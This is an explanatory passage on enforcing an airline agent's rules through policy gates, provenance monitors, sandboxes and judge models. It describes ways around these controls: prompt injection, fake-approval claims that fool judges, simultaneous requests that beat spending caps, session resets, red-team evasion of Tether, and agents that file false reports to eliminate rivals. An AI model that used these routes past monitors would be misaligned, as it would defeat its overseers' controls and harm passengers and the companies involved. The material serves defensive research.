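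The history consists of events. In AgentCore, the policy engine records a `request` event when it authorises a call, a `response` event when the tool succeeds, and an `error` event when it denies a call or the tool fails.

In words, N2 becomes: refuse a refund if the agent's refund requests for this account over the last 24 hours, including this one, add up to more than $500. The temporal version below adapts an example from AWS, with shortened names for the tool and gateway:

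```
forbid (
  principal,
  action == AgentCore::Action::"pay_refund",
  resource == AgentCore::Gateway::"airline"
)
when temporal {
  exists (paid: Long).
    (sum x for (x: Long), (t: Timepoint).
      where (formerly within 24h (
        AgentCore::Action::"pay_refund"::request{
          eventResource: resource,
          input.account: context.input.account,
          input.amount: x
        } && tp(t)))) == paid
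    && paid > 500
};
```

`sum` adds the amounts of all matching requests, and `formerly within 24h` limits these to the last 24 hours. The line with `input.account` restricts the sum to the account in the current request. The variable `t` gives each request its own place in the history, so two refunds of the same amount both count. The airline also needs a `permit` rule for refunds, because Dogwood, like Cedar, denies requests by default.

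Suppose the agent tries to pay three refunds to one account:

| Refund requested | Total including this refund | Verdict | Total carried forward |
|---|---|---|---|
| $180 | $180 | Allow | $180 |
| $190 | $370 | Allow | $370 |
| $150 | $520 | Deny | $370 |

N1 allows all three, since each is below $200. The engine records the refused call as an error, so the $150 doesn't count toward the limit. The agent could still pay this account $130.

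If the rule added up `response` events instead of `request` events, an agent could send all three refunds at once, before any had finished. Each check would compute a total of zero, and the account would receive $520. InfoQ reports an AWS example of this, in which three simultaneous $2,000 transfers get past a $5,000 cap.

Counting requests causes a less serious error. If the gate allows an approved $300 refund and the payment system then fails, the failed attempt still counts toward the total. A second attempt would bring the total to $600, so the gate would refuse it. The airline should accept this error because staff can pay the refund by hand.

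Dogwood can also limit an approval to one refund. A condition with the operator `since` can require that a supervisor approved a refund within the last hour and that the agent has completed none since. The condition must count only completed refunds, because counting requested ones would block the request being checked. As a result, two refunds sent at the same moment might both use one approval. The airline should tie each approval to one booking and amount anyway, and doing so limits the damage to a duplicate payment.

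### Dogwood's limits and roadmap

N2 covers all refunds to an account in a day, but AgentCore keeps a separate history for each session. AWS's *Temporal policies* warns that the caller supplies the session ID and can begin a new count by starting a new session. If the airline gives each conversation its own session, a passenger who writes three times in one day can receive refunds of $180, $190 and $150.

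The airline's own software could assign one session to each account and day. A more reliable design would have the payment system keep the total and an interceptor, the program that adds facts to a request, pass that total to Cedar. The payment system would have to reserve the new amount as it reports the total, because otherwise the gate could check two simultaneous refunds against the same $370.

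AgentCore also limits each condition to a 24-hour window, each policy to three temporal operators and each engine to 25 temporal policies. When somebody adds or changes a temporal policy, AgentCore ends the open sessions, and new ones start with an empty history. After an edit at noon, the count would therefore exclude the morning's refunds.

The 24-hour window does not match N2 exactly, because a refund at 6 p.m. on Monday still counts at 5 p.m. on Tuesday. The Dogwood rule is stricter than a calendar-day limit, so it causes some false blocks but no additional misses.

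Cedar's automated analysis tools also don't work on policies with temporal conditions, which is why AWS made Dogwood a separate language. Ray's results on running totals suggest that a program could still analyse a simple rule like N2, but Cedar's tools can't. This limitation also affects other adopters, such as NVIDIA, which chose Cedar in November for OpenShell, its sandbox for agents. The reasons Raman (2026) gives in *Cedar as the policy language in OpenShell* include that programs can reliably compare Cedar policies and that Cedar offers a path to temporal ones. In Dogwood, at least, a team has to give up reliable comparison to get temporal policies.

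Temporal rules are also easy to write incorrectly. AWS's *Securing AI agents with temporal policies in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* (2026) presents seven rules for an invented banking agent, and several don't do what the text describes. One is meant to cap the trades in a session at $60,000, but the printed rule adds up requests for market prices. Another is meant to stop the agent from trading after 15 minutes without contact from a human adviser, but the printed rule permits trading only then. Running each rule on one sequence of events it should allow and one it should refuse would have exposed both mistakes.

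When AWS released Dogwood, its roadmap included time windows tied to the clock, which would let the airline write N2 for a calendar day. It also included rules about what must eventually happen, which would let the airline state duties like the one in N5. A gate still couldn't make the agent send the message, though. The roadmap also included rules for coordinating several agents, such as handing over a task.

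AWS described the open-source interpreter as a tool for trying out the language, not for production use. Anyone who builds their own system needs trustworthy timestamps, authenticated events and durable storage for the history. AWS has since released a local engine for Dogwood, as well as Strands Box, a sandbox for agents that uses the engine.

### Tracing influence with an event graph

Dogwood can check that an email's recipient matches an address returned by an earlier lookup. This is not enough for N3 once the agent has looked up two bookings in the same session, because both addresses are then in the history and the rule would let the agent send one passenger's itinerary to the other. The gate also needs provenance, a record of which earlier inputs may have influenced the email.

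Forge, the monitor presented in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, stores provenance as a graph. Each message, tool call and tool result is a node, with arrows to the later events it may have influenced. When the model writes a message, Forge adds arrows from everything in its prompt, because nobody can tell which parts the model used. If two agents work at the same time, their events are connected only where a message or result passed from one agent to the other. A chronological list of events would not show which events are connected.

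The policy is in Datalog, a language designed for querying databases. A Datalog rule derives a new fact when all its conditions hold. The conditions can include facts that other rules derived, or facts that the same rule derived earlier, which makes the rule recursive. The following rules, written here with "if" and "and" in place of Datalog's symbols, refuse an outgoing email when both untrusted text and private data may have influenced it:

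```
tainted(E)  if  untrusted_input(E)
tainted(E)  if  depends_on(E, F) and tainted(F)

private(E)  if  private_input(E)
private(E)  if  depends_on(E, F) and private(F)

deny(A)     if  external_email(A) and tainted(A) and private(A)
```

Suppose a hotel sends the airline a document. The agent summarises it, looks up a booking, and then proposes an email to an outside address. The graph contains four relevant events:

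- **e1** is the hotel's document, which the airline classifies as untrusted.
- **e2** is the model's summary, which depends on e1.
- **e3** is the booking record, which the airline classifies as private.
- **e4** is the proposed email, which depends on e2 and e3.

Forge derives the refusal as follows:

1. The document is untrusted input, so e1 is tainted.
2. The summary depends on e1, so e2 is tainted.
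3. The email depends on e2, so e4 is tainted.
4. The booking record is private input, so e3 is private.
5. The email depends on e3, so e4 is private.
6. The email is going to an outside address and is both tainted and private, so Forge denies it.

The same rules work if ten summaries and messages separate the document from the email. The derivation always ends because the graph has a finite number of events. Forge can apply the rules without determining whether the document contained an attack or why the model proposed the email.

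This policy is not the same as N3. If the airline classified passengers' messages as untrusted, the policy would refuse to send a passenger her own itinerary, because she wrote the request and her address is outside the airline. A rule for N3 could instead compare the recipient with each booking that may have influenced the email:

```
deny(A)  if  email(A, Recipient) and influenced_by(A, E)
             and booking_record(E, B)
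             and not may_receive(Recipient, B)
```

Here `influenced_by` follows the arrows back through any number of steps, and `may_receive` is true for staff and for the passenger on booking B. The rule prevents the mix-up between two passengers, but it also blocks some harmless emails. Once the agent has looked up both bookings in one conversation, every later email depends on both, so the gate blocks emails to either passenger. The airline could avoid this by starting a new prompt for each booking.

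Like any gate, Forge must cover every relevant action, and its graph must contain every relevant event and dependency. Forge can block a permitted action if the graph has an unnecessary arrow, or miss a violation if an arrow is missing. If code opens its own network connection without using the libraries that Forge monitors, Forge neither records nor checks that connection. Datalog has no built-in support for time, so writing N2 in it would mean handling the timestamps by hand. Dogwood is the more natural choice for N2, and Forge for N3.

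### Forge on customer service and shared approvals

*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* tested Forge on τ²-Bench, a newer version of the customer-service benchmark τ-bench. Three models attempted 50 airline tasks and 114 retail tasks four times each. The written policy stayed in the prompt throughout, and Forge added a Datalog version of it. The table gives the share of attempts that succeeded, first without Forge and then with it:

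| Model | Airline | Retail |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78.5% → 86.0% | 88.4% → 89.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 63.0% → 77.5% | 82.9% → 86.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.5% → 81.0% | 87.5% → 87.3% |
| Average | 74.7% → 81.5% | 86.3% → 87.4% |

Forge blocked at least one action in 33 of the 150 combinations of a model and an airline task. The success rate in those 33 rose by 31 percentage points, which accounts for the entire average gain. The refusals seem to have helped the models find a correct solution. Gemini succeeded three fewer times in 200 airline attempts, which could easily be chance.

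The retail result is less clear. Success rose by 8 points in the 72 combinations where Forge blocked something, but fell slightly in the 270 where Forge blocked nothing. That fall can only be random variation, and it is almost as large as the average gain of 1.1 points.

The checks add little time or expense. With 32 agents running at once, the median check took 0.72 milliseconds, measured from the agent's program. Average running time rose by less than 7% in both domains, and the cost of the models rose by less than 4%.

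Forge can also trace approvals. In a test on MALADE, a system in which several agents look for links between drugs and health problems, an agent had to get approval before querying the US drug-label database. The approval had to appear in the history of the same agent session, so another session couldn't reuse it. The agents made 40 unapproved queries in 15 runs without Forge and none in 15 runs with it. All the answers were correct in both conditions. Forge increased the average run time from 59 to 67 seconds, because a blocked agent had to request approval and try again.

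A similar rule blocked a coding agent from publishing code until security scans had covered every recent edit. Requiring only an earlier scan would not be enough, since the agent could change the code afterward.

### Security against usefulness

Forge has greater drawbacks when agents have to work with untrusted text. AgentDojo is a benchmark in which some tool results contain an attacker's instructions. The AgentDojo experiment used GPT-4o, a much older model than those in the customer-service test, with five rounds of 97 ordinary runs and 949 attacked runs. In every configuration below, the harness also repeated the user's request after each batch of tool results, a simple defence that comes with the benchmark.

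| Additional defence | Attacks that succeeded | Ordinary tasks completed | Tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.1% | 83.7% | 72.5% |
| Tool filter | 3.1% | 73.4% | 69.5% |
| Forge with its provenance policy | 0.9% | 62.5% | 63.8% |
| Forge with the FIDES policy | 0.6% | 33.2% | 34.4% |

FIDES, an earlier system by Costa and colleagues, labels information by how trustworthy and how confidential it is. Its policy forbids any consequential action once untrusted content has entered the agent's context. An airline agent that had read a hotel's document therefore could not pay a refund, even if the passenger had clearly requested it. The policy also forbids sending confidential information to unauthorised destinations.

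Forge's provenance policy separately checks whether the user asked for this kind of action and whether the action's target came from an acceptable source. The agent could read the hotel's document and still pay the refund, as long as the account number came from the booking system and not from the document.

The FIDES policy cuts successful attacks by only another 0.3 percentage points, and the agent completes about half as many ordinary tasks. That small advantage disappears if the count excludes attacks where Forge blocked every harmful call, which leaves rates of 0.2% for the provenance policy and 0.3% for FIDES. The remaining attacks succeeded through the agent's final reply to the user, which Forge did not check in this experiment. An airline would need to send replies through a gate too.

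The comparison may be unfair to FIDES as a whole, because the researchers implemented only its policy inside Forge. The original system also has a planner that can hide tool results from the model and reveal them selectively. Hiding an untrusted document would keep the agent's context clean for longer.

CaMeL, an earlier design by Debenedetti and colleagues, goes further in this direction by separating control from data. It plans the steps from the user's request before carrying them out, so what the agent reads along the way can supply values for the steps but cannot add new ones. Developers have to build the agent around CaMeL, while Forge can monitor an existing agent.

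Whether the provenance policy is worth using depends on how common attacks are. If 100 of every 100,000 requests were attacks and the AgentDojo rates applied, the policy would prevent about 13 successful attacks but leave about 21,000 more ordinary tasks unfinished. That would not be worthwhile for hotel recommendations but might be for large payments. The tool filter, which has a model choose the permitted tools based on the user's request, is a reasonable compromise for less serious actions. In the same example, it would prevent about 11 successful attacks and leave about 10,000 more ordinary tasks unfinished.

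These figures come from tasks designed around untrusted text, and the τ²-Bench results show that a gate can also raise the completion rate. The airline should measure how provenance rules affect the completion rate on its own requests before applying them to every tool.

### Trying a command in a disposable copy

Forge works best when an action has clear arguments, which a coding agent's terminal commands often lack. *Tether* describes a system from Google DeepMind that runs a command before deciding whether to accept its effects.

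Tether first starts the command with a temporary layer on top of the file system. The command can read the real files, but any changes go into that layer. A proxy holds each outgoing network request. If the policy permits every action that Tether infers from the command's system calls, Tether commits the file changes to the real system. Otherwise it discards them.

The policy relies on sensitivity labels. Each file has a label such as Public, Internal, Sensitive or Secret, in ascending order. The agent's context also has a label, which reflects the most sensitive information the agent has read. Tether updates the labels after each permitted action:

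| Action | Effect on the labels |
|---|---|
| The agent reads a file | The context's label rises to at least the file's label |
| The agent writes what it knows to a file | The file's label rises to at least the context's label |
| A program copies a file | The copy takes the original's label |
| A program combines several files | The result takes the highest label among them |

The agent can copy a Sensitive file without reading it, which leaves the context's label unchanged. A folder can also have a label that raises the labels of files copied into it. A separate scale, from Trusted to Untrusted, follows the same rules, so one policy can protect both private data and important system files.

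Suppose an airline's coding agent uploads a status report to a supplier's website, and the policy allows uploads of Public files only:

| Step | Action | Report's label afterwards | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Upload the report | Public | Tether releases the upload |
| 2 | Copy the passenger list into the report | Sensitive | Tether commits the copy |
| 3 | Upload the report again | Sensitive | Tether drops the upload |

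The commands in steps 1 and 3 are identical, so a gate that checked only the command would treat them the same way. The label also stays attached through any number of intermediate copies. A policy based on event history alone would have to describe the chain of copies, and *Tether* argues that such policies can cover only a fixed number of steps.

System calls show which files a program opened but not what it did with their contents. If a script reads one file and then writes another, Tether treats data from the first as having reached the second. This makes it less likely to miss a real transfer, but it also blocks some harmless actions. For example, a search through the whole disk opens every file, including secret ones, and Tether then counts the agent as having read them all.

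Tether can discard a command's file changes, but not messages that have already been sent. It checks a held network request against everything the command has done so far, then forwards or drops it. If a script sent a permitted refund request and then tried to change a protected file, Tether could discard the change but not recall the refund. Edit automata have the same limit with actions they cannot fake.

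### How well Tether works, and on what share of cases

The researchers replayed recorded runs from two coding-agent benchmarks, MonitoringBenchHonest and LinuxArena. In some runs the agent did only its assigned task, and in others it also pursued a harmful goal. The researchers compared Tether with Claude Code's auto mode, in which a language model reviews commands. They tested auto mode with its standard rules alone and with Tether's policy added as text.

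| Monitor | MonitoringBenchHonest: harmful runs detected | MonitoringBenchHonest: harmless runs blocked | LinuxArena: harmful runs detected | LinuxArena: harmless runs blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tether | 100% | 2.3% | 100% | 5.0% |
| Auto mode | 86.9% | 35.3% | 97.9% | 5.7% |
| Auto mode with Tether's policy | 82.4% | 14.7% | 98.6% | 1.7% |

Tether detected all 344 harmful runs within its scope. The model-based monitor sometimes gave different verdicts on the same run, and it missed harmful behaviour inside scripts because it received only the command line. But on LinuxArena, the monitor with Tether's policy missed only two of 145 harmful runs and blocked about a third as many harmless runs as Tether did.

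Most of Tether's 74 false blocks involved actions that an organisation might still want to know about. In 50 cases, the agent had edited a protected file without being asked to, often while installing software. In another seven, it had contacted a website that the task did not mention. The other 17 came from commands that opened sensitive files, such as the disk search.

The results probably overstate how well the policy would work on new tasks. A language model helped write the policy, and the researchers repeatedly tested drafts on benchmark runs and revised the rules that performed badly. They used the same general rules for every task but adjusted the labels and permitted websites to fit each task's description. They also replayed recordings, so the experiment could not show whether an agent would finish its work after a refusal.

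The perfect detection rate also covers only runs in which Tether could trace every action. According to *Tether*, no formal monitor can detect the harm in 28.2% of MonitoringBenchHonest runs and 22.1% of LinuxArena runs, because recognising it requires understanding the content. One example is a malicious change to a file that the agent is allowed to edit.

Another 36.3% and 71.5% involved background processes or databases. Tether can detect these and either block them or ask the user, but it cannot yet follow the data through them. The paper does not make clear whether these percentages refer to all the runs or only to those outside the main test. Either way, this limitation matters to an airline that keeps its bookings in a database.

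The researchers also had another model try to get past Tether on ten tasks. It succeeded in 40% of attempts against an early version, which exposed gaps in how Tether traced file operations. After two rounds of repairs it never succeeded, though the test covered only actions within Tether's scope. Tracing also slowed commands considerably, and Tether could not read encrypted web traffic outside the simulated services.

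When attacks are rare, most blocked tasks can be harmless even if the false-block rate is low. If an organisation runs 1,000 coding tasks a day and one is harmful, a monitor with perfect detection and a 5% false-block rate stops about 51 tasks, of which 50 are harmless. The researchers suggest that Tether could ask a person about some of these cases instead of refusing them. The reviewer would have to stay alert through 50 false alarms a day to catch the one harmful task.

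## Rules that need judgement

N4 forbids emails that reveal health information without need, and no exact test can decide whether the information is needed. Airport staff need to know that a passenger uses a wheelchair, but her hotel may not need to. A judge model can read each email and estimate whether it breaks N4, and the gate can use that estimate as one more fact about the request.

### From a score to a verdict

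The judge receives the norm, the proposed email and context such as who the recipient is and what the passenger asked for. It returns a score, say from 0 to 1, where a higher score means a violation is more likely. The airline chooses a threshold, and the gate blocks any email whose score reaches it.

With a threshold of 0.5, the gate blocks an email telling the hotel about the wheelchair, which scores 0.8. The email to airport staff scores 0.2 and goes out. A third email tells one of the passenger's colleagues that the passenger changed her flight "because of the surgery". It scores 0.45 and also goes out, although it breaks N4. Lowering the threshold to 0.4 would stop it, but would also block every harmless email that scores between 0.4 and 0.5.

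As with Tether, even a low false-block rate can mean mostly false alarms when violations are rare. Suppose the agent makes 100,000 calls, of which 1 in 1,000 breaks the norm, and the judge catches 95% of violations and wrongly flags 2% of compliant calls:

| | Blocked | Allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violating calls | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Compliant calls | 1,998 | 97,902 | 99,900 |

Only about 1 in 22 blocked calls is a violation. Reviewing them all at one minute each would take a person 35 hours. Raising the detection rate from 95% to 99% would catch four more violations, while cutting the false-block rate from 2% to 0.2% would let through about 1,800 more compliant calls.

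The airline can also send the judge fewer calls. Suppose an exact rule selects only the 2,000 calls that could contain health data, and all 100 violations are among them. At the same error rates, the judge would block 38 compliant calls instead of 1,998. The real number of blocked compliant calls would probably be higher than 38, because an email that mentions a wheelchair is harder to judge than one about a seat change.

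### The best attainable trade-off

The enforceability theorem described earlier assumes that the judgements the gate relies on are always correct. Ray also works out what a gate can achieve with a fallible judge. The Neyman-Pearson lemma, a standard result in statistics, gives the lowest possible false-block rate for any miss rate the airline will tolerate.

In this invented example, the judge returns only three scores:

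| Score | Share of violating emails | Share of compliant emails | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 70% | 2% | 35 |
| Medium | 25% | 8% | 3.1 |
| Low | 5% | 90% | 0.06 |

The best rule first blocks emails whose scores have the highest ratio of violations to compliant emails. Blocking only high scores misses 30% of violations and blocks 2% of compliant emails. Blocking medium scores as well misses 5% and blocks 10%. The gate can miss exactly 10% of violations by blocking every high score and a random 80% of medium ones, which blocks 8.4% of compliant emails. No other rule based on these scores blocks fewer compliant emails at that miss rate, because blocking low scores instead would stop far more of them for each violation caught.

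The limit applies to any software that reads only the text of the email. Even a combination of several models can't beat the best possible rule for that text. A single judge may do much worse than that rule, so a better model can still help. But if the text doesn't show why the hotel needs to know about the wheelchair, the airline has to supply that fact from another source.

### Calibrating the threshold

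The airline doesn't know these percentages in advance, but it can collect emails that people have labelled as violations and use their scores to set the threshold. Ray uses conformal calibration, which gives a guarantee for a finite number of examples without assuming anything about the shape of the score distribution.

Suppose the airline has 99 labelled violations and wants to miss at most 5% of new ones. It sets the threshold at the fifth-lowest of the 99 scores. If the next violation comes from the same source as the others, its score is equally likely to have any rank among the 100. The check misses it only if its score is one of the lowest five, so the chance of a miss is at most 5%.

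With fewer than 19 examples, even the lowest place has a probability above 5%, so the method can meet the target only by blocking everything. Stricter targets need more examples. If a conversation can include up to ten emails and the airline wants at most a 5% chance of any violation getting through, it can allow a 0.5% miss rate per email, which takes at least 199 labelled violations. Ray shows that calibrating on whole conversations avoids dividing the target by ten, but people then have to label whole conversations.

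The guarantee requires future violations to resemble the labelled ones closely enough that their order carries no information. This condition fails if the airline collects only violations that led to complaints, or if a new model starts writing the agent's emails. The 5% is also an average over the samples the airline might have drawn, so an unlucky sample can produce a threshold that misses more than 5% of violations. The guarantee doesn't limit false blocks.

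Ray tested 23 judges, including general models and models built as guards, on 132 short instructions from AgentDojo: 97 ordinary user tasks and 35 goals that an attacker might plant. Depending on the judge, a random attack scored above a random ordinary task 66% to 86% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Larger models were not consistently better, and no judge was reliably better than Gemma-2-9B, a fairly small open model.

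At a 5% miss target, calibration made every judge block everything, mainly because the sample was too small. The method needs at least 19 examples, but each round of calibration used only half of the 35 attacks, so even a perfect judge would have blocked everything. The 10% target gave a more informative result, with Gemma-2-9B missing 1% of attacks but blocking 78% of ordinary tasks.

The judges received only the instructions, not the tool call or the conversation, so these figures may understate how well they could do at a gate. In a separate test, Ray gave three small models 123 pairs of cases. Both cases in a pair had the same action and instruction, but the instruction came from the user in one and from untrusted tool output in the other. A model with 7 billion parameters scored the unauthorised case higher 96.7% of the time, counting ties as half. The figure was 56.1% for a 3-billion-parameter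 model, and the smallest model did no better than chance. An airline should therefore give its judge the source of each instruction and check that the judge can use this information.

### When blocking changes what happens next

A threshold that works on recorded emails may work less well in a live system, because the agent reacts to being blocked. If the gate stops an email that mentions surgery, one agent might give up and another might rewrite it to say "following her recent medical event" and try again. Ray proves that two systems can have the same judge accuracy and behave identically without a gate, yet need different amounts of blocking to stay safe. The airline cannot tell which of these systems it has from recordings made without the gate.

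Ray then ran an agent on AgentDojo's attacked tasks with two different judges at the gate, using 949 runs for each condition:

| Judge at the gate | Calls blocked | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 4.7% | 25.4% |
| 3-billion-parameter model | 78% | 0.4% | 18.0% |
| 7-billion-parameter model | 12% | 3.2% | 24.3% |

The smaller model stopped most attacks by blocking most calls. The larger one's improvement could be due to chance. When Ray compared 389 tasks with and without the larger model as the gate, 29 attacks succeeded only without it and 22 only with it. Some of those 22 may reflect ordinary variation between runs, but they show why counting prevented attacks isn't enough and the airline has to run the agent with the gate switched on.

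An attacker can also change what the judge reads without changing the action. Ray added a 16-token claim that an administrator had already approved the request. At a fixed threshold of 0.5, this raised the miss rate by 20 to 60 percentage points for 8 of the 11 judges tested. If an airline knew the largest increase any attacker could cause, it could try to compensate by calibrating to a lower target. But a 20-point increase is larger than an entire 5% target, and testing some attacks cannot establish the largest possible increase. It is safer to keep untrusted text away from the judge where possible and to have the gate look up approvals itself.

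### Judges that work from written policies

A judge can check an action against a whole policy at once, or it can supply small facts and leave the reasoning to other software. In *GuardAgent* (2024), a guard model plans how to check another agent's action, then writes and runs code that performs the check. It was correct in over 98% of cases on a test of access to medical records and over 83% on a test of safety rules for web agents. Code applies a rule exactly, but the check can still fail if the model writes the wrong code.

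*ShieldAgent* (Chen, Kang and Li, 2025) prepares the rules in advance. GPT-4o extracts them from policy documents and rewrites them as logical rules about yes-or-no facts. It then splits vague rules, merges duplicates and groups the remaining rules by action. When an agent proposes an email, models and other tools determine the facts that the email rules depend on, and a program checks each rule.

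The rules have weights learned from examples of safe and unsafe actions. The system adds up the weights of the rules that hold if the agent acts, does the same for not acting, and turns the two sums into probabilities. Suppose a rule against needless disclosure has a weight of 3, and a rule that the agent should do what the passenger asks has a weight of 1. If a passenger asks for an email that breaks the first rule, the two options compare like this:

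- **Sending** satisfies only the second rule, which gives e¹ ≈ 2.7, or 12% of the total.
- **Not sending** satisfies only the first rule, which gives e³ ≈ 20.1, or 88% of the total.

The system allows the action only if the probability of acting minus the probability of not acting is at least a margin set by the operator. Here the difference is −76 percentage points, so a margin of zero would block the email. The weights keep one badly extracted rule from causing constant false blocks. Weighting suits N4, where considerations compete, but it would be a mistake for N1, because several minor rules in favour of a refund could together outweigh the limit.

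Chen and colleagues tested the system on recorded runs of web agents, including some in which attacks had made the agent break a policy. It judged about 91% of the runs correctly, compared with 83% for GuardAgent, and wrongly flagged 4.8% of the safe ones. If that rate held in the example of 100,000 calls, the system would block almost 4,800 compliant ones. Each check took over 30 seconds, half as long as with GuardAgent, but passengers would still have to wait if a gate consulted the system before every email.

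ShieldAgent raised compliance in live use, but not to a reliable level. On tasks in GitLab, a platform for software projects, the share of successful runs that followed the policy rose from 22.8% to 50.7%.

### Google's semantic governance policies

Google sells an agent platform with a feature that judges proposed tool calls. Pogorelec (2026), in *Google's semantic governance policies can block an AI agent's tool call*, reported in November that the feature was in preview. An administrator writes rules in plain English. According to Google Cloud's *Overview*, the system doesn't translate them into a policy language. When the agent's model proposes a tool call, a gateway sends the call, the rules and the conversation to a second language model, which checks whether the call matches what the user asked for and whether it complies with the rules. If either check fails, the gateway replaces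 the call with a denial message.

Pogorelec describes a finance agent that may send unreleased results only to addresses at its own company. The judge allows an email to the company's controller and denies one to an outside investor. The agent then reads a document containing hidden instructions to delete some drafts. The judge denies the deletion because the user never asked for it. No administrator had to foresee that attack and write a rule against it, which is the main advantage of checking the user's intent.

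The verdict is "allow" or "deny", with a written reason. There is no score, so the airline can't adjust a threshold and has to control the balance of errors through the wording of its rules. Google Cloud warns that terms such as "reasonable" and "expensive" work worse than specific numbers. "Without need" in N4 is similarly vague. A better version might allow health details only in emails to staff working on the passenger's flight, and only if she has asked for assistance.

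Google's examples also include refund limits, such as $75, but an ordinary policy engine can check an amount exactly and with much less computation. A sample log entry in Google Cloud's *Configure semantic governance policies* shows one refund check using 1,859 tokens. At that rate, 100,000 checks would use about 186 million tokens.

Approvals are a more serious problem. In another of Google's examples, a rule forbids launching a marketing campaign without a manager's approval. The user writes that a named manager has approved the budget, and the judge allows the launch. If the airline enforced N1 this way, a passenger might get a $5,000 refund by writing that a supervisor had agreed. Google advises customers to keep their other access controls and warns that verdicts may vary. The judge also doesn't evaluate streamed responses, so the airline would have to turn streaming off.

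### Predicting a violation

The judges above assess an action the agent has already proposed. *ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025) instead estimates whether the agent is heading towards a violation. It uses a Markov chain, a table of how often one situation leads to another, learned from recorded runs.

Experts first choose a few yes-or-no facts that describe a situation. For a household robot, these might be whether the stove is on, whether the robot is in the kitchen and whether it has been away for ten minutes. The program then counts how often the robot moved from each situation to each of the others in recorded runs. For example, the robot turned the stove on in 31 of the 184 steps that began with the stove off and the robot in the kitchen. The monitor uses these counts to calculate the chance that the robot will never reach an unsafe situation, and it intervenes if that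 chance falls below a threshold.

For N4, suppose the agent emails an outside company in 20% of conversations in which it opens a medical form, and 40% of those emails break the norm. If the norm can't be broken any other way, the chance of staying compliant is 92% when the agent opens the form and 60% when it starts the email. With a threshold of 90%, the monitor would intervene only when the agent starts the email, before it has proposed a finished version.

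Wang, Poskitt and colleagues tested two responses on a household robot controlled by GPT-4o-mini. The monitor either stopped the task or added a warning to the model's prompt:

| Response | Threshold | Unsafe runs | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 40.6% | 59.4% |
| Stop | 90% | 2.6% | 10.4% |
| Stop | 50% | 21.4% | 41.1% |
| Warn | 90% | 14.1% | 47.7% |

Warning at 90% was safer and more productive than stopping at 50%. But one run in seven was still unsafe, so a warning can't replace a gate where a violation causes serious harm.

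In simulated driving, the monitor gave a warning before every violation in seven scenarios. With a threshold of 30%, it raised no false alarms, and its warnings came 0.01 to 15.84 seconds ahead. The longest lead time in the study, 38.66 seconds, came at a threshold of 70%, but the false-alarm rate there was 100%, so the earlier warning does not show that the monitor predicted violations better.

The predictions rest on only 30 recorded runs per task or scenario. The researchers calculate that a formal guarantee would require at least 185 runs for driving and 530 for the robot. The method also assumes that the chosen facts capture everything relevant about the past. If the agent is more likely to reveal a diagnosis after an angry message, but "angry passenger" is not among the facts, the prediction will be wrong.

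### Agents that report one another

On a platform where many companies run their own agents, it may be impossible to put a gate in front of every agent or pay a judge to read everything the agents do. *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, the study of sanctions mentioned earlier, tests whether agents can alert the judge to violations by reporting one another.

The study simulated three kinds of competition, in which agents advertised products on social media, ran rival chatbots, or fished a shared lake. Half of the agents in each group were bad actors. Some were prompted to win at all costs. Others used a model that the researchers had fine-tuned on bad advice and insecure code, neither of which was related to the competitions.

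Even the fine-tuned agents learned to misuse the reporting system. In the advertising and chatbot competitions, they filed false reports against rivals, and some wrote in their reasoning that this would eliminate competitors. When every report led to removal, good agents disappeared almost as fast as bad ones. In the lake scenario, the same agents' reports were mostly accurate, probably because a rival who overfishes leaves fewer fish for everyone else.

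The researchers compared five ways of handling reports. A score of 1 in the table means that the system did no better at separating bad agents from good ones than removing agents at random. The ranges cover 12 combinations of competition and bad actor:

| What happens after a report | Lowest score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the reported agent | 0.74 | 3.14 |
| A small judge model checks the report first | 0.92 | 5.07 |
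| As above, but remove the reporter if the judge rejects the report | 0.72 | 6.83 |
| Weigh reports by the reporter's record, then check | 1.25 | 7.65 |
| As above, with growing penalties for false reports | 1.77 | 4.47 |

Removing false reporters worked very well against agents that lied constantly, but it also removed honest agents that made one mistake or that the judge had wrongly contradicted. The last method was the most dependable, ranking first or second in 11 of the 12 combinations.

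It gives each reporter a reputation:

reputation = (2 + valid reports) / (3 + valid reports + k × (1 + 2 + … + false reports))

Every agent starts with a reputation of 2/3. With k = 3, one false report lowers it to 1/3, and a second lowers it to 1/6. The judge examines an accused agent only when the reputations of the agents reporting it add up to at least 2/3. A single new agent can therefore trigger a check, but one that has already made a false report needs others to report the same agent. Because each false report carries a heavier penalty than the last, an agent can't maintain its reputation by mixing true reports with false ones.

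Reports also ease the base-rate problem. If agents report 200 emails, half of which break N4, the judge from the earlier example catches 95 violations and flags only 2 compliant emails. But it misses the violations that nobody reports.

The results depend on models at every stage. A model with only 0.6 billion parameters ruled on the reports, and GPT-5-mini decided which agents had really broken the norms. GPT-5-mini agreed with a stronger judge 81% to 89% of the time. The study didn't include agents that try to deceive the judge directly, for example with a false claim of approval like the one in Ray's experiment.

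An airline can switch off its own agent without waiting for reports from others, so sanctions would be most useful against other companies' agents. If a travel agency's agent repeatedly passed on passengers' medical details, the airline could stop sending it booking data. That would protect later passengers, but not those whose details the agent had already shared.

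## Testing a policy before and after it takes effect

Any of the airline's rules could be wrong, and an error can cause months of wrongful refusals or payments before anyone notices. The airline can first test the rules on their own, which takes seconds. It can then try the policy on chosen cases, then on real traffic without blocking anything, and finally with the gate blocking an agent's actions.

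### Searching all possible requests

Suppose two departments each write a rule about refunds above $200:

```
permit (principal, action == Action::"pay_refund", resource)
when { context.amount > 200 && context.approved };

forbid (principal, action == Action::"pay_refund", resource)
when { context.amount > 200 };
```

Each rule looks sensible by itself, and a test with an unapproved $300 refund passes because Cedar refuses it. But the two rules conflict. An analyser can find the conflict by translating the rules into a formula and asking a solver whether any request satisfies the permission and escapes the prohibition:

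amount > 200 and approved and not (amount > 200)

No amount is both above 200 and not above 200, so the permission can never take effect. If the airline adds `unless { context.approved }` to the prohibition, the last part becomes "not (amount > 200 and not approved)". The solver now finds a solution, such as an approved refund of $201.

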